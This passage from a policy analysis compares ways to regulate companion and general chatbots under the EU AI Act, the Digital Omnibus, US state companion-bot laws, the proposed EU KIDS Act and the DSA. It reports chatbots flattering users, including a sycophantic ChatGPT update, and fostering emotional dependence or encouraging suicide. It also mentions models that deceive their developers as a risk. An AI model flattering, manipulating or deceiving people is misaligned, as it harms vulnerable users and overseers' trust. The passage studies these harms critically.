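A new use must fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk must be at least equal to that of the uses already listed. Article 7 gives eleven criteria for comparing the risks. The European Commission's first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), adds that novelty or public concern is not enough and that the risk must be "demonstrable and comparable".

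Companion chatbots would meet the risk criteria more easily than the customer-service bots of 2021. They process intimate data, which may include details of a user's health or sex life. Some users are children, and the criteria treat age as a source of vulnerability. Damage to health never counts as easily reversible. The Commission may also rely on reports and documented allegations, so it would not have to wait for a court to decide whether a chatbot caused a death. When it considers whether existing law already offers victims redress, it must disregard claims for damages. The lawsuits by bereaved parents would therefore not count as a reason to leave companion chatbots off the list.

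Other criteria weigh against classifying companion chatbots as high-risk. Most users can stop whenever they like, and the Commission must consider benefits such as relief from loneliness. The trials found mostly small average effects, which makes it hard to show that companions for adults are as risky as software that decides who gets a job. The case for high-risk status is probably strongest for companions made for children.

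However strong the case, companionship fails the other test. Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems under the AI Act*, sets out every use in Annex III, and none of them is companionship or emotional support. Three of the areas come close:

- Biometrics includes emotion recognition. But the definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data. A companion that detects sadness in a user's voice might already be high-risk, while one that detects it in typed words is not.
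- Essential services includes systems that decide which emergency patients need care first. The Commission could perhaps add a chatbot that a public health service uses to support people waiting for a therapist.
- Education might have room for a chatbot that counsels pupils at school.

The quick route could therefore cover emotional support in some institutions, but an app that keeps someone company at home would be hard to fit into any of these areas. Even if lawmakers created a ninth area for companionship, it would apply only to systems intended for that purpose, so it might miss the general-purpose chatbots that accounted for most companionship use in Kirk and colleagues' survey.

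### The first yearly review

The European Commission published its first review on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. It had consulted the member states at meetings in May and June 2025, where most of the governments present saw no need to change the list of bans, and many said the same about Annex III. One suggested a ban on AI intended to create or spread harmful software, but the Commission thought other EU laws probably covered such AI and only marked the idea for further monitoring. The Commission did not examine the eight areas, since that review is not due until August 2028.

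The governments' main reason was lack of experience. The high-risk duties did not apply yet, authorities could not yet enforce the bans, and the European Commission had not finished its guidelines on classification. That is a good reason to leave the listed uses unchanged for a while, but a weaker reason to wait before acting on chatbots. Most chatbot providers have no duty under the Act to report harm, so a few more years of experience with the high-risk tier won't produce evidence of that harm. For the review, the Commission also consulted the public and analysed databases of AI incidents, which are more likely to include harmful conversations.

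When the Commission considers a new ban, it asks whether a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights in a way that Article 5 does not cover, and whether other EU laws leave a gap. Even if both are true, it can only propose legislation.

### A test instead of a list

Cabral argues that the limit to eight areas defeats the purpose of the quick route, because the Commission has no power to act when AI creates a serious danger in a new area, even if the danger is clear. Cabral would have preferred a test in which each provider assesses its own system's risk to people's fundamental rights, and the result determines whether the system is high-risk. The uses in Annex III would still be presumed high-risk, and a provider could rebut that presumption only on the grounds that already exempt some listed systems.

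Under this scheme, the maker of a companion app would have to consider how its product affects lonely users, even though the annex does not list companionship. A provider whose product was close to the high-risk threshold would also have a reason to add safeguards, because a safer product might avoid the high-risk duties.

A list can also include too much and too little. It covers some systems because of where they are used, even if their role is minor. A tool that removes duplicate files from a set of job applications is part of recruitment, so its provider may have to document why it deserves an exemption. But a wellbeing chatbot that doesn't qualify as a medical device can affect someone's mental health and still have only disclosure duties. Both errors arise because lawmakers judged typical uses in advance, and nobody has to assess the particular system before it is sorted. A case-by-case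 test could correct both and weigh a system's benefits against its risks.

Lists are usually defended on the ground that they give legal certainty, which was also the Commission's reason for rejecting general criteria in 2021. Cabral replies that a closed list is certain only until lawmakers change it. A company may spend years developing a product that no list mentions, release it, and then face new duties after a public alarm, as happened with general-purpose models. A stable test would let the company estimate its duties early.

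The present list seems to leave companies uncertain. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports on 15 interviews and a focus group with companies and civil-society organisations. Participants generally accepted regulating by risk, but some did not know whether their products were banned, high-risk or neither. The classification affected their budgets, development time and sales. Some companies avoided high-risk systems altogether, even when they lost business as a result. Civil-society organisations worried that vague exemptions would let providers deliberately misclassify their systems. The study cannot show how common these problems are, because it had few participants, who were selected for their range of views.

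These interviews weaken the case for the list but don't justify a general test. If companies struggle to match a product to a written list, they would probably struggle more to estimate its risk to fundamental rights. In Schnitzer and colleagues' study, practitioners had trouble even when they had definitions and examples in front of them. A general test would also require the makers of spam filters and other harmless software to do some assessment.

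A company that wants light duties would also be judging its own product. Cabral acknowledges this objection but answers that the presumption would keep protection at least at its present level, that authorities could check providers' work, and that providers know their systems best. The first answer is convincing for uses already on the list. For companion chatbots, which are not on it, protection would depend on honest assessments and active authorities. Even an honest provider can miss a problem, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

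Such a test would probably be most useful for widely used products outside the list's eight areas, which is a narrower use than Cabral proposes. The list works well enough for recruitment software and exam scoring, so providers of those products would gain little from a fresh assessment. Cabral suggests introducing the test if the 2028 review finds that the eight areas no longer suffice, rather than reopening the Act immediately, because a sudden change would itself create uncertainty.

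### The Digital Omnibus

The first real revision came sooner and for a different reason. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but neither the technical standards nor many of the national authorities were ready. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, would have started these duties six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027.

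Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, in December 2027 and August 2028. This gave companies more certainty about when to be ready, but the duties will not apply before then, even if the standards are finished early.

Lawmakers had to hurry because the original deadline would have applied without an amendment. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and gave final approval on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mondaq reported that a dispute over product-safety law had delayed a deal expected in late April. The Council approved the text on 29 June, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

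The revision did not add an area to Annex III, so general chatbots and companions stayed in the same tiers. Its main addition was the nudification ban, the only ban lawmakers have added so far. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the ban was not in the Commission's proposal and that the Council and Parliament added it in March 2026. The Commission published its yearly review of the bans two months later, so the published review cannot have prompted the addition.

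### What part Grok played

The scandal over sexualised images made with Grok probably helped bring about the ban, but the evidence is circumstantial. Lawmakers added the ban in 2026, the same year Ofcom opened its investigation into the images, and the ban extends to general chatbots that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

But the European Union does not mention Grok in the regulation. It gives a broader reason for the ban, which is the widespread use of AI systems that make such images and the spread of "nudification" apps. Some governments also wanted the ban for their own reasons. Ireland's minister responsible for AI called her country a "strong and determined advocate" for it, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Grok may have added urgency to an idea that already had support, but the official documents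 do not show whether the ban would have passed without Grok.

The ban still allows a chatbot provider to develop a model that can make intimate images. Before offering it to the public, the provider must take measures such as removing images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The European Union considers these measures adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. If users still get around them, the provider must make reasonable corrections.

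Lawmakers could apply the same method to some conversations, for example by prohibiting a chatbot that foreseeably and repeatedly encourages suicide and has no reasonable safeguards. Emotional dependence would be much harder to regulate this way. An authority can examine a single image and decide whether it is unlawful, but dependence develops over weeks, often through replies that are harmless on their own.

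### How long corrections take

| Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the chatbot notice, April 2021 | Duty applies, August 2026 | About 63 months |
| Commission proposes the high-risk duties, April 2021 | Duties apply to Annex III systems, December 2027 | About 79 months |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | First duties for models apply, August 2025 | About 32 months |
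| Ofcom opens its Grok investigation, 2026 | EU ban applies, December 2026 | At most 11 months |

The last figure is measured from the official response, which came somewhat after the first images appeared. It is also a poor guide to how fast the EU usually acts, because a bill to amend the Act was already before Parliament and the Council, with a pressing deadline. Criminal law already treated much of the material as abuse, and few people would defend it. A rule on companion chatbots would have none of these advantages except, perhaps, a suitable bill.

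The chatbot notice took 63 months mostly because of the ordinary pace of EU legislation. About 39 of those months passed before the Act entered into force, and the other 24 were a transition period for companies and authorities. Even narrow changes can be slow. Cabral mentions a targeted amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act that took more than a year and a half from proposal to approval. The notice needed no technical standards or outside assessors, and its wording hardly changed during the negotiations. Sharing a bill with the disputed rules on face recognition and foundation models may have delayed it somewhat. A separate law could have avoided that delay, with or without risk tiers.

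The tiers had no place for models, so lawmakers had to draft a new kind of rule in the middle of the negotiations. Because the Act was still unfinished when ChatGPT appeared, they could add the rules to it instead of starting a new law. The Act entered into force about 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and the duties for models applied after a further 12-month transition. A new proposal might well have taken longer.

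The design is much more clearly responsible for delaying the high-risk duties, by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for AI in regulated products. These duties depend on the standards and assessment bodies of product-safety law, which were not ready for AI. Simpler duties, such as recording complaints and reporting serious harm, would mostly not have needed those standards or bodies.

For companion chatbots, most of the delay caused by the limit to eight areas is still to come. If the Commission waits for the 2028 review and then immediately proposes a ninth area, the change would enter into force around April 2029 if lawmakers work as fast as they did on the Omnibus, which took about eight months. At the pace of the original Act, it would enter into force in November 2031. Companies would probably then get a transition period. If the Commission could add areas by delegated act,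 the change could take effect three to six months after its decision. The limit could therefore delay the change by anywhere from a few months to about three years.

The Commission may propose an amendment whenever it thinks one is necessary, without waiting until 2028. Parliament and the Council can also add measures the Commission left out, as they did with the nudification ban, but only if a suitable bill is already under negotiation.

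## Rules written for chatbots and large online services

Lawmakers who think a chatbot is in too light a risk tier can write a separate law for chatbots instead of changing the tiers. Twelve American states have done so, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Regulators can also apply an existing law for large online services, as the European Commission did with ChatGPT in August 2026. Less than three weeks later, the Commission proposed new duties for chatbots that children can use. These rules mostly depend on what a chatbot can do, who uses it or how many people use it, and they don't change its risk tier.

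### The first laws in California and New York

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several interactions and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A system can meet this definition even if the company does not sell it as a companion, so Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. The law exempts customer-service bots, some video-game bots and stand-alone voice assistants.

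New York's 2025 law is narrower. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, it defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asks unprompted emotional questions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A provider might escape the law by removing the unprompted questions, even if its users stayed just as attached.

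| | California's SB 243 | New York's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are talking to AI | Tell users at the start and every three hours |
| Suicide and self-harm | Have a protocol and publish its details | Have a protocol |
| Users known to be minors | Remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content | No extra duties |
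| Reports to the state | Yes | No |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

The duties on suicide go well beyond Article 50 of the AI Act. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots*, an analysis of a later bill, explains that a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must at least refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The Commission left this kind of moderate duty out of its options in 2021. All twelve state laws now include some version of this duty.

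The two states enforce their laws differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243 lets injured individuals sue, which could lead to large damages claims. A family can act without waiting for a regulator, but it may have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, and transcripts alone are rarely enough to do so.

SB 243 has applied for less than a year, too short to tell whether it prevents self-harm. Companies must report on their protocols to California's public health department, according to a governor's message reproduced by the California Legislature. These reports can show what procedures companies have, but a referral to a hotline doesn't show whether the person called or was helped. In its *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), JCOTS, a commission of Virginia's legislature, recommends reviewing the effects of chatbot laws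 after they pass. Such reviews would be especially useful because lawmakers are copying one another before anyone has results. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states this year.

### Stricter rules for children

Both states passed a second law within about a year. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026 and replaces SB 243's rules for minors. SB 243 protected minors only when the operator knew their age, which gave operators a reason not to find out. Under the new law, an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that excludes minors must check ages and explain how it does so, but avoids most of the other duties.

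Eichen and Leong list what operators that admit children must do from July 2027. The duties include:

- assessing the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot
- publishing a child safety policy
- submitting to independent audits
- turning off memory of past conversations by default
- alerting a linked parent, or giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, if there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide

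Under the first duty, an update that makes an ordinary chatbot more agreeable could require a fresh assessment in California if it counts as a substantial modification. The AI Act does not cover this case.

New York's second law goes further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", and it lists twelve features as unsafe for minors. These include suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, flattering the user, and encouraging the user to keep their conversations secret. The operator must withhold these features from every user until it has established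 that the user is an adult. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

Article 50 would allow a flattering update like OpenAI's of April 2025, but such an update would probably break this law if it reached anyone whose age OpenAI had not checked.

New York's law exempts customer-service bots, but only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". The shop's delivery bot from earlier can discuss chest pain and stay in the AI Act's disclosure tier. For the bot to qualify for New York's exemption, the shop would have to make sure that it can't discuss such topics. Because filters are unreliable, many ordinary shop bots could fail to qualify if the exemption is read literally.

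Business groups objected to this breadth. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* criticised an earlier draft that would have stopped chatbots from saying "I" or "my", which would have affected almost every chatbot in use. The final text has no such rule. Brinsa, a consultant, reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) that the trade group Tech:NYC still fears companies will restrict tutoring and homework tools. Brinsa also repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which could be either welcome encouragement or forbidden flattery.

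It is also unclear whether a single bad reply breaks the law. The text refers to features that produce such output "at any point", without requiring a pattern. A service that sends minors ten million replies a day, with one in a million implying a friendship, would produce ten such replies a day. If each counted as a violation, the penalties could reach $250,000 a day. California generally requires reasonable measures instead, so a careful company has a better defence there. New York's rule is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but it may also punish companies for errors that no current method can fully prevent.

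### China's draft rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, look for signs of dependence, and have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. A provider would also need a security assessment once its service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

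The draft would protect adults as well as children from dependence, unlike the second laws in California and New York. But it would also reduce users' privacy, since a provider can't look for signs of dependence without analysing what people confide in it.

### The EU KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") on 17 September 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* describes the act's aim as protecting minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Most public attention went to its age limits for social media. Article 14 concerns two kinds of chatbot, "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots".

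In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) expects the boundary between these categories to be hard to predict but of little legal importance, because both have the same duties. This is an advantage over the risk tiers, since a company gains nothing by calling its companion a general assistant. It still matters whether a chatbot is covered by the proposal at all. A homework tutor that also chats about a pupil's weekend might be a general conversational chatbot or might fall outside the proposal.

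Article 14 would apply to chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to:

- avoid features and behaviour that simulate a personal relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- by default, not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it
- assess risks before release and, unless they are very small companies, keep monitoring afterwards
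- give parents tools to allow and control use by children under 13

*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) says the duties would apply unless the provider had confirmed with an age check that the user was over 18. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

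Some evidence supports including general chatbots in such a law. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of 970 French minors in June 2026. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, and 16% regularly used AI companions. Of those in this age group who used any generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. A law limited to companion apps would not cover at least some of these conversations.

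The survey results are less encouraging for parental controls, because parents who don't know that their child uses a chatbot are unlikely to adjust its settings. Parents estimated weekly use among the youngest group at 26%, well below what the children reported, and only 32% of parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with AI.

The ban on designs that create dependence will be the hardest part to apply. Roeingh describes a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these messages is clearly harmful, but over several months they may draw the child away from other people. The provider would have to predict this before release. It could test for obvious warning signs, such as a chatbot that presents itself as irreplaceable or acts upset when the child leaves. But Kirk and colleagues needed a month-long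 trial to measure attachment in adults, and a company that tested how dependent a chatbot can make children would face serious ethical objections.

Some of the behaviour also comes from training, which Article 14 does not expressly mention, as Roeingh notes. A small company that builds a companion chatbot on another developer's model would have to correct behaviour it did not create. It can do part of this with instructions and filters.

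The AI Act's authorities would supervise these duties. The AI Office would presumably supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would normally supervise a companion chatbot built on someone else's model. Using existing bodies avoids the delay of setting up new ones, but the AI Office has few staff for the work it already does. Galissaire also warns that the same feature may come under several laws with different supervisors, which makes coordination more important.

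The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes the decision to treat companion and general chatbots together, but asks for clear definitions and independent checks. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on the proposal. It could enter into force in May 2027 if they work as fast as they did on the Digital Omnibus, or in December 2029 if they work at the pace of the AI Act.

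### A child who confided the night before

Limits on memory can hide warning signs from a chatbot. Suppose a 13-year-old tells a general chatbot one evening that she wants to die, then opens a new conversation the next day and asks for help with a goodbye letter to her friends. The request is alarming in light of the first conversation, but if the chatbot can't access that conversation, the letter could be about changing schools.

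| Law | The first evening | The next day |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The chatbot must have identified itself as AI | No rule on using the disclosure |
| California's SB 243 | Refer her to a crisis service | No rule against using the disclosure |
| California's Adam's Law | If the threat is credible and imminent, alert a linked parent or give her a direct way to reach a crisis line | Memory is off by default |
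| New York's 2026 law | The chatbot must not promote or facilitate suicide | The chatbot must not use the disclosure |
| Proposed EU KIDS Act | Avoid dangerous designs | The chatbot may use the disclosure if safety requires it |

New York's law has the worst result. It forbids a chatbot to use personal or health information that a minor revealed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session, with no exception for safety. If the girl had returned to the same open conversation at eight in the morning, ten hours later, the chatbot could have used what she said. It could not have done so in a new conversation, and by noon it could not have done so even in the original one. The law does not define a session, so the operator may not know which case applies. Brinsa relays a similar example about a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet containing peanuts.

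Lawmakers set the limit because a chatbot that remembers a child's fears can seem like someone who knows the child, and a company could use those fears to keep the child talking. The KIDS Act's exception is the better compromise because it allows a warning without letting the chatbot use everything else it has learned.

The exception is still difficult to build. A chatbot can't take an old conversation into account unless there is a record of it. The company could store all conversations and search them whenever a new request seemed risky, but a request for a goodbye letter may not seem risky on its own. Or it could store only a short warning that the girl had mentioned suicide, which would reveal less but might make the chatbot treat her as suicidal for months after a remark she didn't mean. The exception also allows the chatbot to use the disclosure but doesn't clearly require it to, so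 a cautious company might prefer to store nothing.

California's rule on linked parents is a partial solution that doesn't depend on the chatbot's memory. If the company alerts a parent on the first evening, someone who knows the girl can watch over her the next day. This works only if she has linked an account to a parent and the parent is not the reason for her distress, and the company may choose the crisis line instead.

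### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on online services such as social networks and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

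OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* says the figure is a monthly average for the six months to March 2026.

According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties. It must assess and reduce risks from ChatGPT, including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Independent auditors will check its compliance. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT is about to become the first AI chatbot*.

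The duty on mental well-being covers a harm that the AI Act's tiers largely miss, and it protects adults as well as children. It applies regardless of how much computing power OpenAI used to train the model or what purpose the company states for ChatGPT.

It is less clear whether the duties cover ordinary conversation. ChatGPT came under the DSA because it can search the web, but it answers many questions without searching. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service". *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the decision does not appear to separate these functions. It compares the decision with Snapchat's designation, which covers its social network but not its private messages.

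If a suicidal teenager gets a dangerous reply that involved no web search, OpenAI could argue that its search engine was not involved. The Commission could answer that the DSA also covers risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including the chat function on that ground. Even if that argument failed, they think the risk assessment could still examine how OpenAI designs and uses its model, because both affect the search results. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act raises a similar difficulty.

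The most useful duty may be the one that lets researchers vetted by the authorities request data from OpenAI to study risks such as harm to mental health. Until now, estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress have come mainly from OpenAI. If researchers could follow changes in use over time, with proper protection for users, they might learn more than they can from the published percentages. But access may be limited if the duties do not cover chat.

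The campaign group CCDH (2026) wants the EU to clarify that the DSA applies to all chatbots and to add "online chatbots" as a separate category when it reviews the law in 2027. This would end the argument over whether chatbots count as search engines, and would also confirm that the DSA's existing categories did not quite fit them.

### What a user threshold can and cannot measure

A threshold based on users has an advantage over one based on computation because it applies heavier duties once a service has many users, without anyone having to predict what they will use it for. If ChatGPT lost most of its users, the case for those duties would weaken.

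But the number of users is a poor measure of the danger to each user. Suppose a general assistant has 160 million users in the EU and makes one in 2,000 of them seriously dependent, while a companion app has 2 million users there and makes one in 20 seriously dependent. The assistant would have 80,000 dependent users and the app 100,000. The DSA's strictest duties could apply only to the assistant, although the app would harm more people and be a hundred times as dangerous for each user. These rates are invented, but a product designed to sustain a relationship could plausibly have a much higher rate than one used mostly for recipes and homework.

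The size trigger makes sense for the DSA's other concerns, such as elections, which a search engine can't affect much without a large audience. Size is also a reasonable way to decide which companies can afford audits. But a companion chatbot can harm a lonely person even if it has no other users, so for the harms of companionship, size is a better reason to add duties for large services than to exempt small ones.

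### Replika and data-protection law

One argument against any new chatbot law is that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already protects users. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, find no specific EU framework for AI companions but note that the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act may apply to them.

In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka, the American maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority was concerned about children, because Replika had no effective age check and Luka had no valid legal basis for processing their data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

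The case shows that regulators can enforce existing law quickly and forcefully. The Italian authority intervened about two months after ChatGPT appeared, long before the AI Act was in force, and it did not need Replika to be on a list of high-risk uses. Almost any companion chatbot processes personal data, so a company can't easily avoid the GDPR by changing its product's design.

The violations concerned data and age checks, so a company could correct them without changing how its chatbot behaves. It could verify users' ages, explain clearly what it does with their data, establish a valid legal basis for using it, and still offer adults a companion that says it is sad when they leave. Data-protection law has no direct rule against making someone dependent on a chatbot, though it can affect such behaviour indirectly, for instance by limiting what data the company may keep.

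BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which draws on practical tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, similarly finds EU law promising on paper but limited in practice against manipulative designs that cause dependence. In BEUC's view, the GDPR's standards are hard to apply to language models, and the AI Act's ban on manipulation often fails to cover psychological harm. BEUC represents consumer organisations and favours stronger protection, but the Italian case supports its point about dependence. The GDPR provides useful additional protection for children and private data but leaves most of the gap open.

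### The same assistant under the new rules

The small company's general assistant from earlier is a test case for these laws. It gains a memory, and many users come to treat it as a therapist, but it stays in the AI Act's disclosure tier throughout.

| Law | When it would cover the assistant |
|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Probably once it can remember its users |
| New York's 2025 law | Only if it also asks emotional questions unprompted |
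| New York's 2026 law | From its release |
| Proposed EU KIDS Act | Probably from its release, if minors can use it |
| DSA's strictest duties | Only with 45 million monthly users in the EU, and only if it counts as a search engine or platform |

Three of the five rules would probably cover the assistant by the time its users treated it as a therapist, however the company marketed it. They avoid the main weakness of classifying by intended purpose because they either depend on what the assistant can do or cover general chatbots from the start. California's test also takes added memory into account.

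These rules also create fixed categories. The most important boundary is now the user's age. In New York, a company's chatbot would not be allowed to flatter a 17-year-old or imply a friendship with them, but it could do both once they turned 18. Lawmakers have good reasons to protect children first, but most of the experimental evidence on attachment comes from adults. In the EU, the KIDS Act would do nothing for lonely adults, and the DSA would help them only on the largest services.

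Adults may need more protection as companies change how they earn money. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argues that putting advertising in ChatGPT gives OpenAI the same incentive as social networks to hold people's attention. Goutbeek wants the planned Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer law, to address this. Such a law could limit designs that exploit the attachment of users of any age, though, as with the KIDS Act, it would be difficult to decide when attachment becomes dependence.

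Broad definitions also cause problems. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* examines a bill in the US Congress for systems whose main purpose is to simulate personal interaction, and finds that it might cover ChatGPT, Gemini and even language-learning apps such as Duolingo. A narrower definition would keep rules for companions from applying to language apps, but it would miss the general assistants that people confide in. New York's second law and the KIDS Act use a broad definition and limit particular features instead. That seems the better choice, because a ban on telling users they were missed, for example, would hardly affect a vocabulary app.

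A list of features can also become outdated, but it may be easier to correct than a list of uses. New York's attorney general can issue a regulation adding to the list any design feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors. The European Commission has no comparable power over chatbots under the AI Act. But New York's faster process also lets one official change the rules for almost every chatbot in the state, and companies may have little time to adapt.

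## Duties triggered by capability, by developer or by observed harm

A law can also base a company's duties on a test result, the developer's size or an injury that has already happened. These triggers might suit chatbots better than a label fixed at release, because chatbots keep changing. However, an update that makes a popular chatbot more flattering is hard for any of them to catch. OpenAI's release checks did not stop such an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, and ChatGPT would have stayed in the same tier under the AI Act.

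### Capability thresholds

Under a capability threshold, a developer must add particular safeguards once a test shows that its model has a dangerous ability. For example, if a model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus, its developer might have to block such answers and protect the model from theft before releasing it. A model without that ability would need neither safeguard, however much computation its training took.

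Several leading AI companies set such thresholds in their own safety policies, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must define some for the most important systemic risks. The developer usually chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. It can update a threshold quickly but can also weaken it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by their capabilities, in consultation with industry.

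A capability threshold also needs a reliable test. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes to a prompt's format. A developer that tests only one format may get a reassuring result by luck.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that dangerous properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. They point out that if finding such a property brings expensive duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. Compulsory tests by outsiders would weaken that incentive, but somebody would still have to decide what to test for. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that computation is much easier to define, measure and verify. This helps explain why lawmakers use it as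 a substitute.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers instead of to particular models or uses. In their example, it would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general AI. Lawmakers would choose the amount, and would probably need to update it less often than a technical threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

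The proposal borrows from financial regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, since the safety of a widely used system depends on what its developer keeps doing. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, while a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

This approach also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it found in its models, and on the tests it used to look for them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or create a substantial risk of severe harm. It might also have to publish a current description of how each of its public models is supposed to behave.

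California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are partly based on the developer. Both combine a compute threshold for models with a financial test for the company, and both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this combination a possible step towards a law based on developers alone. The combination keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation notes that SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment of its threshold, whereas the European Commission can amend its own by delegated act.

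A developer might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They have no very good answer to the other main objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. This is already a serious limit for companion chatbots, because a company can spend far less than $1 billion to build an app that lonely teenagers depend on. Their proposal was meant for other risks, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

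### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have done so. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

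Monitoring can reveal a problem that no lawmaker or tester thought of, so the rule needs less updating than a list of uses or abilities. Its main weaknesses are that somebody may have to be hurt first and that the provider makes the initial judgement about the cause. A more basic problem is that neither article applies to most chatbots, because they are not high-risk.

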